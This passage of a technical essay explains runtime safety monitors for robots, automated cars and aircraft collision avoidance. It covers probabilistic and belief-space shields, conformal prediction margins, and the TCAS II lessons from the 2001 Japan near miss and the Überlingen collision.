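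Trautman's robot had a fallback like this. When a collision was imminent, it stopped moving forward but kept turning on the spot to look for an opening. Trautman thought people found this easier to understand than a robot that stopped completely. One customer worked out what it was doing and kept stepping in front of it. The robot moved at 0.3 metres a second, so it could stop almost at once. A car on a motorway has no comparable fallback because it cannot stop that quickly.

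A planner can also limit how much help it needs from others. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) measures how far one agent's move reduces another's options for avoiding a collision, compared with the move people would normally expect. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the other agent has no safe option left. A monitor could reject moves with high scores, such as cutting across a pedestrian's path. The pedestrian would then have more safe options, so an unexpected reaction would be more likely to be safe. The score depends on which move counts as normal, which the designer has to choose.

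Even the fallback may require too much room in a dense crowd. The dining-hall robot took about half a second to stop from full speed and updated its plan every tenth of a second. If people may walk straight at it at 1.3 metres a second, Mitsch and colleagues' formula for passive safety requires about 0.9 metres of clearance at full speed. At 0.3 people per square metre, evenly spaced people stand 1.8 metres apart. If they and the robot are each half a metre wide, a robot midway between two of them has 0.4 metres on either side. It would have to slow to about 0.12 metres a second to meet the requirement. At 0.8 people per square metre, it would have 6 centimetres on either side, which is too little at any speed.

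A fallback that guards against people heading straight at the robot from any side therefore makes the robot freeze again. To keep it moving, the designer has to assume something about people in the fallback too, for example that those walking past will not suddenly turn towards the robot at full speed. This is a much weaker assumption than expecting them to step aside, and it holds even for people who have not noticed the robot, as long as they stay on course.

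## Learning about the others during the encounter

A monitor can start with a cautious assumption set about the other agents and shrink it as it observes them, which gives the controlled agent more freedom as the encounter goes on.

Feng and colleagues prove that a shield can relax in this way and keep its guarantee. In one example, a train responds to commands according to an unknown linear rule. The shield starts with cautious bounds on that rule, measures how the train accelerates, and tightens the bounds. Tighter bounds can only add permitted actions, so any state that counted as safe before still counts as safe. In a harder version, the track has an unknown slope that can change only by a limited amount per metre, and each measurement becomes less useful as the train moves on.

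Knowledge about people goes out of date in the same way, but faster. Suppose the warehouse robot sees someone walking at 0.5 metres a second. If people can speed up by 2 metres per second squared, that person could reach 1.5 metres a second, the worst case in the earlier examples, within one half-second decision cycle. To relax its worst-case assumption for longer, the monitor has to learn something that stays accurate for longer, such as where the person is heading or what kind of agent it has met.

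### Shields that weigh probabilities

A *probabilistic shield* uses a model of how likely the others are to take each action, and blocks the controlled agent's actions only when they are too risky. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, give the example of a service robot in a factory whose corridors may be too narrow for two machines. The model contains the probability of each turn that another machine might take at each junction. While the robot drives along a corridor, the shield calculates p(a), the probability of a collision within a fixed number of steps if the robot takes turn a at the next junction and makes the safest choices after that. It permits the turn only if

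δ · p(a) ≤ p_min

where p_min is the risk of the safest turn and δ is a setting between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, the robot may take up to twice the smallest possible risk. If the safest turn has a 2% risk, the shield allows turns of up to 4%.

Because the limit is relative, the shield always allows at least one turn, whereas a fixed limit of 1% would leave the robot with none. The drawback is that the shield is lenient when every turn is risky. If the safest turn has a 40% risk, the shield also allows a turn with an 80% risk. It is strict when the situation is good, since it blocks every risky turn if even one turn has no risk.

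The researchers tested their shield in a two-player version of the computer game Snake, where each snake tries to be the first to eat five apples. With a shield that looked 15 steps ahead, a learning snake won about 96% of its games and never lost one through a collision. Without the shield, it won about 54%. The calculation took less than a second for up to 17 steps, but the time grew exponentially beyond that. In a similar game, computing a shield in advance for every situation took about six hours, even though it looked only 10 steps ahead.

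When the other snake picks a corridor, the shield recalculates the risks using that choice. This is very limited learning, because the probabilities for the snake's next choice stay the same even if it has turned left twenty times in a row. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020) recomputes the shield at regular intervals from newly estimated probabilities. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the model, the shield and the agent's own policy in one continuous procedure.

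A shield built on a learned model is only as reliable as the model. According to *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), such a shield can give provable safety if there is a formal guarantee of the model's accuracy. That guarantee requires data, and a person crossing one warehouse aisle makes perhaps two or three choices, far too few to estimate a probability. The monitor therefore has to get most of its knowledge from earlier encounters.

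### Turning past errors into a margin

*Conformal prediction* can be applied to any software that predicts people's movements. It uses that software's recorded errors to work out how much room to leave around each prediction, without needing a model of why people move as they do.

The designer collects K encounters that the predictor did not train on, measures the error in each, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. To get a region that contains the person's true position with probability 1 − α, the designer sets its radius to the error at position

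⌈(K + 1)(1 − α)⌉

in that list, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 encounters and a target of 90%, this is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 0.6 metres, the robot keeps an extra 0.6 metres away from every predicted position.

This reasoning works whatever the distribution of the errors. If the new encounter comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest.

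In *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments*, Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann (2023) trained a safety filter to follow a robot's existing controller as closely as possible while staying out of these regions. They tested it in 1,000 simulated runs with four other agents. With a learned controller, the filter cut collisions from 49 to 10 and time-outs from 14 to 8, but the average time to the goal rose from 7.5 to 8.3 seconds. With ORCA, the more cautious method from the previous section, the filter cut time-outs from 27 to 15 and collisions from 3 to 2.

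A guarantee for a whole run needs much more data than one for a single prediction. Strawn and colleagues divide the permitted risk among the 80 steps of a run, so a total of 1% leaves 0.0125% for each step. By their formula, a finite radius then requires at least 7,999 calibration runs, but they collected only 1,000. Their reported 99% coverage is therefore safer to read as applying to individual predictions.

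The percentage is also an average over everyone the robot might meet. If one person in twenty rides a Segway, a 90% region can fail for every Segway rider and still meet its target.

*Adaptive* conformal prediction adjusts the region during operation, enlarging it when predictions miss too often and shrinking it when they rarely do. Feng (2025), in *Runtime Safety for AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, reports that a shield with adaptive regions achieved higher safety rates among pedestrians than the methods it was compared with. Travel times were similar on two pedestrian datasets but longer on a third, where the crowd was dense. The usual guarantee for adaptive methods applies to the long-run share of misses, so several misses in a row could still fall in the same encounter.

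### A plan for each likely response

If the others might do one of several quite different things, the agent can use a *contingency plan*, which has a separate branch for each possibility. A single region around an average prediction describes these possibilities poorly.

*Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (Schweppe and Schmuck, 2025) describes two robots on a floor with five regions. The controlled robot has to enter region 1, but the other robot is standing there, and the two may not be in that region together. If the other robot is already leaving, the controlled robot should approach and wait for region 1 to clear. If the other robot is staying, the controlled robot should go through region 4 to region 2, because the other robot obeys a request to leave only when the controlled robot is in region 2. The planner computes a path for each case, uses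 the other robot's movements to estimate how likely each case is, and steers by a blend of the paths weighted by these probabilities.

A second software layer ensures that the controlled robot eventually finishes its task. It forbids some moves, allows others only a limited number of times, and requires the robot to keep making certain moves. The researchers ran the system on real robots and in simulated driving. The guarantee is conditional, because another robot that ignored requests to leave region 1 could keep the controlled robot waiting forever.

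Contingency plans also need a rule for unlikely cases. Hu and colleagues tested a plan for the road crossing that ignores a type of person while its probability is below a threshold and prepares for the rest. It failed in 3.1% of 1,000 trials in a simplified version of the crossing. The plan treats its current list of types as fixed, so it does not allow for an ignored type becoming likely again a moment later.

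### Making the belief part of the state

A *belief-space filter* includes such changes of mind in the safety calculation. Hu and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Hu developed a way to certify it in 2026.

The car at the crossing doesn't know whether the person is a pedestrian or a Segway rider. It keeps a *belief* b(θ), the probability that the person is of type θ, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each action u_o that it observes:

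b_new(θ) ∝ P(u_o | x, θ) · b_old(θ)

Here P(u_o | x, θ) is the likelihood that a person of type θ takes that action, and ∝ means the results are scaled to add up to 1. The filter uses a bell curve centred on the middle of each type's range of speeds. With the Segway's direction of travel as positive, the centre is 0 metres a second for the pedestrian and 4 for the rider.

Suppose that both curves have a standard deviation of 2 metres a second and that the car starts with a 50% probability that the person is a rider rather than a pedestrian. If the car observes the person moving at 1 metre a second, a speed 2.7 times as likely for a pedestrian as for a rider, the probability of a rider falls to 27%. A second observation of the same speed lowers it to 12%.

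The next step turns the belief into an assumption set. The car prepares only for types whose probability is at least a threshold ε:

Û_o(z) = all actions in U_θ(x), for every type θ with b(θ) ≥ ε

U_θ(x) is the set of actions available to type θ, and z = (x, b) combines the physical state x with the belief b. Hu and colleagues set the threshold ε to 0.2. In the example, the rider's probability falls below ε after the second observation, so the car has to prepare for speeds between −2 and 2 metres a second instead of between −2 and 8. An excluded type's actions return to the set as soon as its probability is back at the threshold. If ε is zero, the car always prepares for both types.

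The filter then solves a revised form of the Isaacs equation from the worst-case model:

V(z) = min{ g(x), max over u_e of min over u_o in Û_o(z) of V(F(z, u_e, u_o)) }

F gives the next physical state and the next belief. The opponent still picks the worst action, but only from the inferred set Û_o(z), which changes as the car learns.

Because V accounts for future beliefs, a car that is still unsure of the person's type can keep approaching as long as it will be able to tell the types apart in time. It may choose a manoeuvre because the person's reaction will reveal their type. The equation also assumes that the opponent knows how the car learns and may choose an action for its effect on the car's belief.

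The resulting guarantee has a new condition, which Hu and colleagues call the *inference hypothesis*. Every action by the other agent must belong to at least one type that the car currently considers likely enough. Harm never occurs if this condition holds, V is exact, and the car starts in the safe set.

### Results at the crossing

The simplified crossing has only five dimensions, so Hu and colleagues could solve it on a grid. The car using the belief filter never failed in 1,000 trials and took 4.7 seconds on average. That was almost as fast as the car that assumed the more likely type (4.5 seconds) and as safe as the car that always prepared for both types (6.3 seconds).

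The full version has 18 dimensions. Seven describe the positions and movements of the car and the person, two represent the belief about the person's type, and nine represent the belief about where the person is going. This is far too many for a grid, so the researchers trained neural networks by the ISAACS method. This produced the less pessimistic filter mentioned under the worst-case model. It kept the car safe in 94.3% of 1,000 trials against an adversary, compared with 77.7% for a filter that used only physical states.

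The completion rates in those trials, 99.8% and 37.6%, exclude only trials that timed out, so they include trials with crashes. Hu and colleagues' stricter count also treats trials with crashes as incomplete. By that count, the belief filter completed 94.1% of trials and the physical filter 15.4%.

The opponent in those trials was also restricted to actions inside the inferred set, so the inference hypothesis held by design. The 2023 paper gives failure rates for three other opponents:

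| Opponent | Contingency plan | Physical filter | Belief filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary restricted to the inferred set | 31.2% | 22.3% | 5.7% |
| The same adversary without the restriction | 51.3% | 8.1% | 36.4% |
| Adversary that ignores the car's beliefs | 1.5% | 7.4% | 1.0% |
| Person walking to a goal, with some randomness | 6.0% | 5.2% | 0.5% |

The belief filter failed about a tenth as often as the physical filter against the person walking to a goal, the case closest to ordinary traffic. It also did best against both adversaries that could not or did not exploit its inference. When the adversary could act outside the inferred set, the belief filter failed more than four times as often as the physical filter. The physical filter kept its failure rate to 8.1% mostly by making little progress, and it timed out in about three quarters of those trials.

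The method can also use a neural network to predict traffic. Wang and colleagues cite scenes from Waymo's recorded driving data as evidence that belief filters reduce overcaution. The main test by Hu and colleagues covered a single intersection, where an oncoming driver suddenly turned across the car's path. The car got through safely with either the belief filter or a worst-case filter, and more smoothly with the belief filter. It crashed when it used a planner that only replanned at every step.

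### Opponents that hide what they are

An opponent can delay recognition by behaving ambiguously. In the worked example, a speed of 2 metres a second is equally far from the centres of both ranges, so it is equally likely for either type. If a Segway rider keeps to that speed, the car's estimated probability for each type stays at 50% indefinitely.

The trained adversary discovered this tactic. In one trial, it alternated between pedestrian-like and Segway-like movements for more than four seconds. The car then deliberately steered left, drawing the person into a movement that revealed they were a pedestrian. Since a pedestrian couldn't get back quickly enough to block it, the car turned right and passed in front of them.

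This ambiguity delays the car but doesn't make it less safe, because the car keeps preparing for both types while it is unsure. A sudden switch is more dangerous. Suppose a Segway rider moves at 1 metre a second until the car has stopped preparing for a rider, then accelerates to 8 metres a second. One observation at the new speed raises the probability of a rider from 12% to about 98%, but by then the rider has already made a move the car wasn't prepared for. This can happen without any intent to deceive, as someone could coast at walking pace and then speed up.

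A lower threshold gives some protection. With ε at 0.01 instead of 0.2, the car would need five observations at 1 metre a second, instead of two, to drop the rider. That makes an accidental mistake less likely, but a patient opponent can produce five misleading observations almost as easily as two. A seller's agent could similarly deliver several small orders to win a large one.

### Certifying the filter

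Hu wanted a guarantee that doesn't depend on perfect inference or a perfect neural network. Repeated testing, as described for the worst-case filters, can provide one. In 20,000 runs against one fixed adversary, the belief filter failed 438 times. If the true failure rate were above 2.66%, the chance of seeing so few failures would be less than 1 in 100,000, so Hu could certify a safety level of 97.34%.

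Most failures came from wrong inference. The person acted outside the inferred set in 475 trials, and 338 of these ended in failure. Of the other 19,525 trials, 100 ended in failure.

Hu therefore trained a classifier to predict, from the starting situation, whether the inference would be correct. In 20,000 new trials, using only starts the classifier accepted, 107 failed, which raised the certified level to 99.21%. The inference was wrong in 101 of those 107. A designer can also raise the certified level by requiring a larger safety value at the start, but in Hu's tests this ruled out many more starting situations for the same level of safety.

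The classifier identifies situations where the filter is likely to work, but it doesn't improve the filter. It rejected 4.67% of starts. If those starts resemble the ones in the first set of trials, more than a third of them would have ended in failure. When it rejects a start, the car has to hand control to a human driver or switch to a more cautious filter, and neither helps much if the person is already close. The check also happens before the encounter begins, so an opponent who looks harmless at first can pass it.

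As with any such test, the certificate covers only the simulated opponent. The table supports Hu's expectation that milder opponents cause fewer failures, at least for ordinary walkers. It also shows how much an adversary can gain by breaking the inference hypothesis more often.

### When caution changes the data

Both Hu and Strawn et al. assume that the controlled agent's actions do not change how the other agents tend to move. This assumption is awkward because a filter is meant to change the controlled agent's actions. If a car brakes earlier than the cars in the calibration data, pedestrians may step out sooner, in which case the recorded errors would no longer give the right margin. New recordings made with the filter running would give a new margin, but using it would change the car's driving again.

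Strawn and colleagues looked for signs of this problem by comparing prediction errors between close and more distant encounters. The errors were nearly identical except in the most distant group, which contained few encounters. This is only indirect evidence, since they did not compare the other agents' behaviour with and without the filter.

Two papers from November 2025 address this problem. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) repeat the calibration until the margin stops changing. In each round, the agent drives with the current margin, records how the others respond, and moves the margin most of the way to the value calculated from the new data. The margin provably converges if each change to it leads to a smaller change in the next round.

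In their simulations, a single calibration was too cautious with two agents and too optimistic with three that all used such margins. With two, it prevented all collisions, but the agent reached its goal in only 90.5% of trials, partly because the two sometimes blocked each other. Repeated calibration raised this to 96.5%, but collisions occurred in 0.5%. With three, the others were outside their predicted regions 40.4% of the time instead of the intended 10%. Repeated calibration lowered this to 11.0%, or 7.1% if the predictor was also retrained in each round. Without retraining, the margins began to change again when the researchers ran more rounds, so the process had not settled.

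Binny and Dixit's guarantee applies once the process has settled, which leaves the earlier rounds unprotected. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, prove safety in every round, at a chosen probability. They start with a radius large enough to be safe and add an allowance for how far people might change their behaviour when the agent changes its own:

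new radius = measured radius + β × (change in the agent's actions)

β limits how strongly the others can react. Since the change in the agent's actions depends on the new radius, the equation is circular, but the researchers solve it with a second constant, κ, which combines β with the planner's own sensitivity to the radius. If the measured radius q is smaller than the current radius r, the new one is

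(q + κr)/(1 + κ)

The test used a simulated quadcopter among five others, starting from a radius of 8 metres. The first measurement gave about 1.31 metres. With κ = 0.6, the formula gives (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6, or about 3.8 metres, so the radius shrinks by a little over half instead of dropping to 1.31 metres at once. After five rounds it was about 1 metre. The radius settled even though the proof that it will do so requires κ to be below one third. No method had any collisions in this test, probably because the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions themselves.

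The difference was much clearer in a simulation of a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it. With both versions of their method, the pedestrian stayed inside the predicted region at least 90% of the time, as intended. With a single calibration, the region almost never contained the pedestrian's whole path. Recalibrating without the extra allowance failed almost as badly in the early rounds and recovered only once the radius stopped changing.

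Three papers from 2026 extend these ideas. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* applies repeated updates to control barrier functions. *When Environments Shift* deals with a wider range of changes between calibration and use, including changes in traffic density, visibility and social norms. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, from November, spreads the calibration across a group of agents, again with a limit on how much each update can change the prediction errors.

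Such limits replace the assumption that others do not react with the assumption that they react in proportion, but people don't always do so. A pedestrian who is about to wait at the kerb may decide to cross instead if the car slows slightly more than usual. This small change in the car's driving puts the pedestrian several metres from where they would have been, and a β large enough to cover that would make the margin too large to be useful. The methods also need between 200 and 1,000 runs per round in these tests, so they can improve the margin for later encounters but cannot correct it during the current one.

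## When another agent breaks the assumption

Accident investigators have documented second by second what happens when another agent breaks an assumption during an encounter between aircraft. Most airliners carry TCAS II, a collision avoidance system that tracks nearby traffic and tells its own aircraft's pilots to climb or descend if a collision threatens. It works independently of air traffic control, as a last resort when controllers fail to keep aircraft apart. It is weaker than the monitors discussed so far because it relies on its own pilots to carry out its fallback, and it also depends on the other aircraft's pilots.

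### How TCAS II picks a direction

*Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1* (2011), a booklet by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, explains the procedure. The unit queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and gets each aircraft's distance, and usually its altitude, from the replies. It divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time until the two aircraft are closest, and similarly estimates the time until they reach the same altitude. Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, the crew gets a traffic warning when both times are below 48 seconds. When both are below 35 seconds, the unit issues a *resolution advisory*, which tells the pilots how to change or limit their vertical speed. Fixed limits on distance and altitude cover aircraft that converge too slowly to trigger the time limits. Warning times are shorter nearer the ground, which reduces unnecessary alerts.

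To choose a direction, the unit projects the other aircraft's path forward and compares it with two paths for its own aircraft, one climbing and one descending. It assumes that its pilots will respond within five seconds and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet a minute. It prefers the direction that gives more vertical separation, but avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can get enough separation without crossing. At cruising altitude, enough separation is 600 feet, or about 180 metres. The unit then selects the mildest instruction that provides enough separation.

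Under these assumptions, an aircraft in level flight that follows the advice for 35 seconds climbs or descends about 700 feet. That is enough if the other aircraft stays level. If the other aircraft moves the opposite way at the same rate, the two end up about 1,400 feet further apart. But if both move the same way at the same rate, the manoeuvre adds no separation. The advice therefore still works if the other crew does nothing, but not if that crew climbs or descends the wrong way.

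Two TCAS II units coordinate by exchanging messages once a second. If the first unit to detect the threat chooses to climb, its message restricts the other unit to descending. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the unit with the higher transponder address reverses its choice. Pilots can still fly in a different direction from the one their unit chose.

If the other aircraft has no TCAS II but its transponder reports its altitude, the unit chooses a direction from the two flight paths alone. It can strengthen or reverse its advice if the other aircraft manoeuvres. If the transponder doesn't report altitude, the unit can only warn of traffic. It cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder. Near the ground, even an equipped aircraft may get no instruction, because the units issue no resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet. AirlineRatings' *How did an ANA B767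 nearly collide with a business jet?* describes a near miss in which a Japanese government jet with TCAS II received no instruction for this kind of reason.

Safety studies cited by the FAA found that TCAS II reduces near mid-air collisions by more than 90%, although it also causes a few. The benefit depends on accurate altitude reports, pilots responding as expected, and the other aircraft not making a move that defeats the advice.

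### The near miss over Japan

On 31 January 2001, a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 was climbing towards 37,000 feet, where a DC-10 from the same airline was cruising. Together they carried 677 people. According to Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission, a trainee controller confused the two flights and told the 747 to descend. About two seconds later, the aircraft's collision-avoidance units, which had coordinated correctly, advised the DC-10 to descend and, a second after that, the 747 to climb.

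The DC-10's crew followed the advice. The 747's captain had already reduced the thrust and decided to continue descending, partly for fear that the aircraft would stall if it climbed. Both aircraft descended, and their recorded altitudes stayed within 100 feet of each other for 15 seconds. The DC-10's unit advised its crew to descend faster. The 747's unit issued advice to climb faster only five seconds before the closest approach, because until then it calculated, based on the assumption that the crew would start following its advice, that a normal climb would still give enough separation.

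In the last few seconds, the 747's captain pushed the nose down further and the DC-10's crew began to pull up. The captain estimated that the aircraft passed about 10 metres apart vertically. The manoeuvre injured 100 people on the 747, nine of them seriously.

Simulator tests suggest that the 747 could have climbed safely. If its crew had followed the advice at once, the 747 would have been at about 37,800 feet when it passed the DC-10, at about 35,700. In another test, the pilots switched to climbing about 20 seconds after starting to descend, roughly when the crew's display showed that the DC-10 was descending too. The 747 then reached only 36,200 feet, so the delay would have cut the gap from about 2,100 feet to 500.

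### The collision at Überlingen

Seventeen months later, on 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev Tu-154M with 69 people on board were both flying at 36,000 feet near the Swiss-German border. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators, gives the sequence:

| Seconds before collision | Boeing 757 | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic warning | Traffic warning |
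| 43 | | Controller begins telling the crew to descend |
| 36 | Unit advises descent, and the crew complies | Unit advises climb, but the crew begins to descend |
| 29 | | Controller repeats the instruction |
| 22 | Unit advises faster descent, and the crew complies | |
| 13 | Crew reports its descent, but the controller misses it | |
| 8 | | Unit advises faster climb, but the crew keeps descending |

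On the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that the unit said to climb. The pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

The controller was working alone and noticed the conflict late. The BFU still concluded that the instruction would have prevented the collision if TCAS II had not reacted, because the 757 would have stayed level. The collision happened because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the 757's crew followed its TCAS unit. The controller did not know that the 757's crew had been advised to descend, and the 757's unit had selected a descent on the assumption that the Tupolev would not descend.

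That assumption was not secure, because international rules were unclear about whether pilots had to follow TCAS II, and the Tupolev's operations manual gave priority to air traffic control. The investigators wanted a single rule that crews always follow the advice. ACAS II Bulletin's *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022) still gives this as the main lesson of the Japanese near miss. Such a rule makes a breach less likely, but complying did not save the 757's crew.

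### Reversing the advice

When another aircraft keeps descending against its advice, the obvious remedy is to climb. The software in the two Japanese aircraft, version 6.04A, could not make this switch when both aircraft had TCAS II. Version 7, which both aircraft at Überlingen carried, could do so under four conditions listed by the BFU:

- The new direction had to promise more separation than the old one, and more than 100 feet.
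- The aircraft already had to be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction.
- At least nine seconds had to have passed since the first advisory.
- At least four seconds had to remain before the predicted collision.

These conditions were never all true at Überlingen, so neither unit reversed its advice. The second condition works poorly in this kind of encounter because two aircraft descending side by side may never get 100 feet apart.

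Version 7.1 added logic to recognise such a *vertical chase*. It applies if either crew acts against its TCAS advice, or if an aircraft without TCAS II moves in a way that defeats the other aircraft's manoeuvre. In a case like Überlingen, the logic would tell the 757's crew to climb and the Tupolev's crew to keep descending, so the new plan would require less of the crew that broke the assumption.

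Real encounters and testing both supported this change. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) attributes the proposal to European observations and dates it to 2004. According to the FAA, European and US teams then validated the changes extensively before the new standard appeared in June 2008. Simulations can show whether a reversal comes in time, but they must assume how pilots will react to an instruction that contradicts the previous one, and pilots' reactions had caused the earlier logic to fail.

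Designers also made other instructions easier to follow. Pilots had ignored most initial advisories to reverse their vertical direction, for example to climb while they were descending. Since version 7, if two equipped aircraft converge from well-separated altitudes, the units first instruct both crews to limit their vertical speed, which probably fits their plans. Some pilots also misunderstood "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" and increased their vertical speed when they should have reduced it. Version 7.1 replaced that instruction with "Level off, level off", even where a smaller correction would have been enough.

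### How soon to reverse

A late reversal can be useless. Suppose two aircraft are at the same altitude, both descending at 1,500 feet a minute, and one unit then tells its crew to climb at that rate. The FAA expects pilots to respond to a second advisory within 2.5 seconds. If the other aircraft keeps descending, a reversal 20 seconds before the predicted collision gives about 760 feet of separation, and one at 10 seconds gives about 260 feet. At 4 seconds, the latest that version 7 allowed, a reversal gives about 13 feet, much less than the height of an airliner.

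The unit needs time to distinguish a crew that is ignoring an advisory from one that is still responding. A crew has five seconds to respond to the first advisory and then needs about three more to reach the required climb rate, so failure to climb in the first eight seconds is only weak evidence of disobedience. Imprecise altitude data can add to the delay, because some transponders report altitude only in steps of 100 feet, and an aircraft descending at 1,500 feet a minute takes four seconds to cover one step.

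The Tupolev's movements were ambiguous. Six seconds after the advice to climb, the pilot pulled back on the control column and the descent stopped getting steeper. A unit on the 757 might reasonably have classified this as the start of a climb. Three seconds later, the pilot pushed the column forward again.

Reversing too early can also create a conflict. If the other crew is only slow to respond and starts to climb just as the first aircraft switches from descending to climbing, both aircraft go up. The units coordinate the reversal, but a crew that has just obeyed one instruction needs time to obey its opposite. The BFU explains that version 7's conditions were meant to prevent frequent reversals, which would make pilots trust the system less.

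ACAS X, the family of systems designed to succeed TCAS II, replaces much of this fixed logic with an optimised policy. Its designers model the probabilities of how each aircraft might move, including unexpected changes in the other aircraft's vertical speed. They assign penalties to collisions, alerts and reversals, and a computer works backwards from the closest approach to find the advice with the lowest expected penalty in each situation. The unit in the aircraft looks up the results in a table.

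The same calculation can determine when to reverse. Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and a reversal a penalty of 50. Reversing now is then worthwhile if it lowers the probability of a collision by more than half a percentage point compared with keeping the present advice. A fuller calculation also includes the option of waiting another second for better information. An unexpected descent changes the predicted risk directly, so the unit doesn't have to decide whether the other crew has disobeyed. But if the model underestimates how often pilots disobey, a policy based on it will tend to reverse too late.

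### Keeping some protection after a breach

The conditional guarantees from earlier sections don't specify what a controller should do once the assumption fails. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of an air traffic system designed for fewer than 100 aircraft arriving at once. If 100 arrive, the system could stop serving aircraft altogether and still satisfy its specification. As in the maze, a false assumption satisfies the specification automatically, so the controller has no requirement left to meet after a breach.

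Their paper sets four goals for a better controller. It should meet its guarantee when the assumption holds, and do as well as it can when the assumption fails. It should keep trying to meet the guarantee even if it would fail in the worst case. It should also help the other agents keep the assumption instead of provoking them to break it. None of the methods they reviewed met all four goals.

One method makes the guarantee *k-resilient*, so it still holds after up to k breaches if a long enough period without breaches follows. For example, a robot might keep enough spare distance to stay safe after one sudden step towards it, then need two seconds to restore that distance. It could cope with one such step every two seconds but not with two in quick succession. Another method adds *recovery transitions*, which are extra responses to forbidden moves. After such a response, the controller can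 still meet its guarantee if the other agents start behaving as expected again. The controller doesn't prepare for breaches in advance, so it can recover only when its situation allows it.

If a breach makes the full guarantee impossible, *robust synthesis* limits the damage by requiring that small breaches lead only to small failures. One way to measure both is to count the time steps in which each side violates its part. Bloem and colleagues note that these methods are still designed for the worst case, so they may achieve less than they could when the other agents are only careless. For that situation, best-effort strategies choose actions that could still succeed against some behaviour by the other agents, even if an opponent could defeat every available action. The 757 at Überlingen was in a similar position near the end. No manoeuvre was safe against everything the Tupolev might do,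 but a climb would have worked if the Tupolev kept descending.

The controller can also hand control to a person. In a method the paper describes, the controller first works out how an opponent could force a failure. It asks for help only if the other agents' behaviour matches that plan, and it does so at least a set number of steps before failure becomes possible. This avoids calling the person for every harmless breach of the assumption, but it works only if the person has enough time to understand the situation.

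These methods suggest that a monitor should generally detect the breach, switch to a fallback that relies less on the other agent, and return to normal only when it is safe. The warehouse robot shows how much depends on detecting the breach. The robot travels at 2 metres a second, and its monitor assumes that people move at no more than 1.5 metres a second, so passive safety requires 4.25 metres of clearance. If the monitor detects someone 10 metres away running at 3 metres a second, it can raise its assumed limit to 3 metres a second, which increases the required clearance to 6.5 metres, and the robot can still brake in time.

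If the person starts running from 4.25 metres away, just after the monitor's last check, the robot continues for another half second before it brakes. It then hits the person at about 1.2 metres a second. To prevent this, the robot would have needed 6.5 metres of clearance, the same as if its monitor had assumed the higher speed from the start. Detecting a breach therefore allows a less cautious assumption only when the monitor has time to respond.

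Returning to normal too soon can bring back the danger, and a monitor that reacts to every small change will switch back and forth. The FAA describes several safeguards against this in TCAS II. Once the aircraft have enough vertical separation, the unit relaxes a climb instruction to an instruction not to descend, but keeps the advisory active. It announces "Clear of conflict" only when the aircraft have passed each other and are moving apart, or when it predicts with confidence that they will pass far enough apart horizontally. During a coordinated encounter, it also won't switch to the shorter warning times used at lower altitudes, because the switch could cancel an advisory and then reissue it. The warehouse monitor could similarly keep the higher speed limit until the runner has left the aisle, even if the runner slows to a walk.

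## How others respond to a cautious agent

Other agents can cause trouble without breaking any assumption, by learning how a monitor responds and acting on it. The customer who kept stepping in front of Trautman's dining-hall robot put nobody in much danger, but each stop delayed the robot. If everybody did this, the robot would be safe but unable to do its job.

### The crossing game

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) models encounters between pedestrians and automated cars at crosswalks as a game of *chicken*, in which each side wants the other to give way but would rather give way than collide. The table shows a simple version with made-up losses in seconds, the pedestrian's listed first. Giving way loses 5 seconds, and a collision counts as a loss of 50,000 seconds for each side.

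| | Car gives way | Car drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian crosses** | 0, 5 | 50,000, 50,000 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | 5, 5 | 5, 0 |

The pedestrian does best to cross if the car gives way and to wait if it drives on. Likewise, the car does best to drive on if the pedestrian waits and to give way if the pedestrian crosses. There are therefore two stable outcomes, one in which the pedestrian goes first and one in which the car does. Which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do.

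Let q be the probability that the car drives on. Crossing then costs the pedestrian 50,000q seconds on average, and waiting costs 5, so crossing is the better choice only if

50,000q < 5

In other words, q must be below 1 in 10,000. Few pedestrians would trust human drivers that far without some sign that the car is slowing down. The Register (2016) reports Millard-Ball's point that pedestrians know human drivers may run them over, and know or will discover that automated cars defer to them. If a car is certain to give way, q is zero, so the pedestrian's best choice is to cross every time, and the car loses 5 seconds at each encounter.

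Manufacturers have a strong reason to build cars this cautious. According to *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians* in Maclean's, Volvo and Google had said they would accept liability for any collision involving their vehicles, which commits them to avoiding all contact with pedestrians and cyclists. Millard-Ball expects the resulting delays to slow the adoption of automated cars in cities. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) describes a 2050 scenario in which Manhattan, San Francisco and even downtown Phoenix are gridlocked. But he also thinks the shift could make neighbourhoods better suited to walking, according to UC Santa Cruz, his university at the time.

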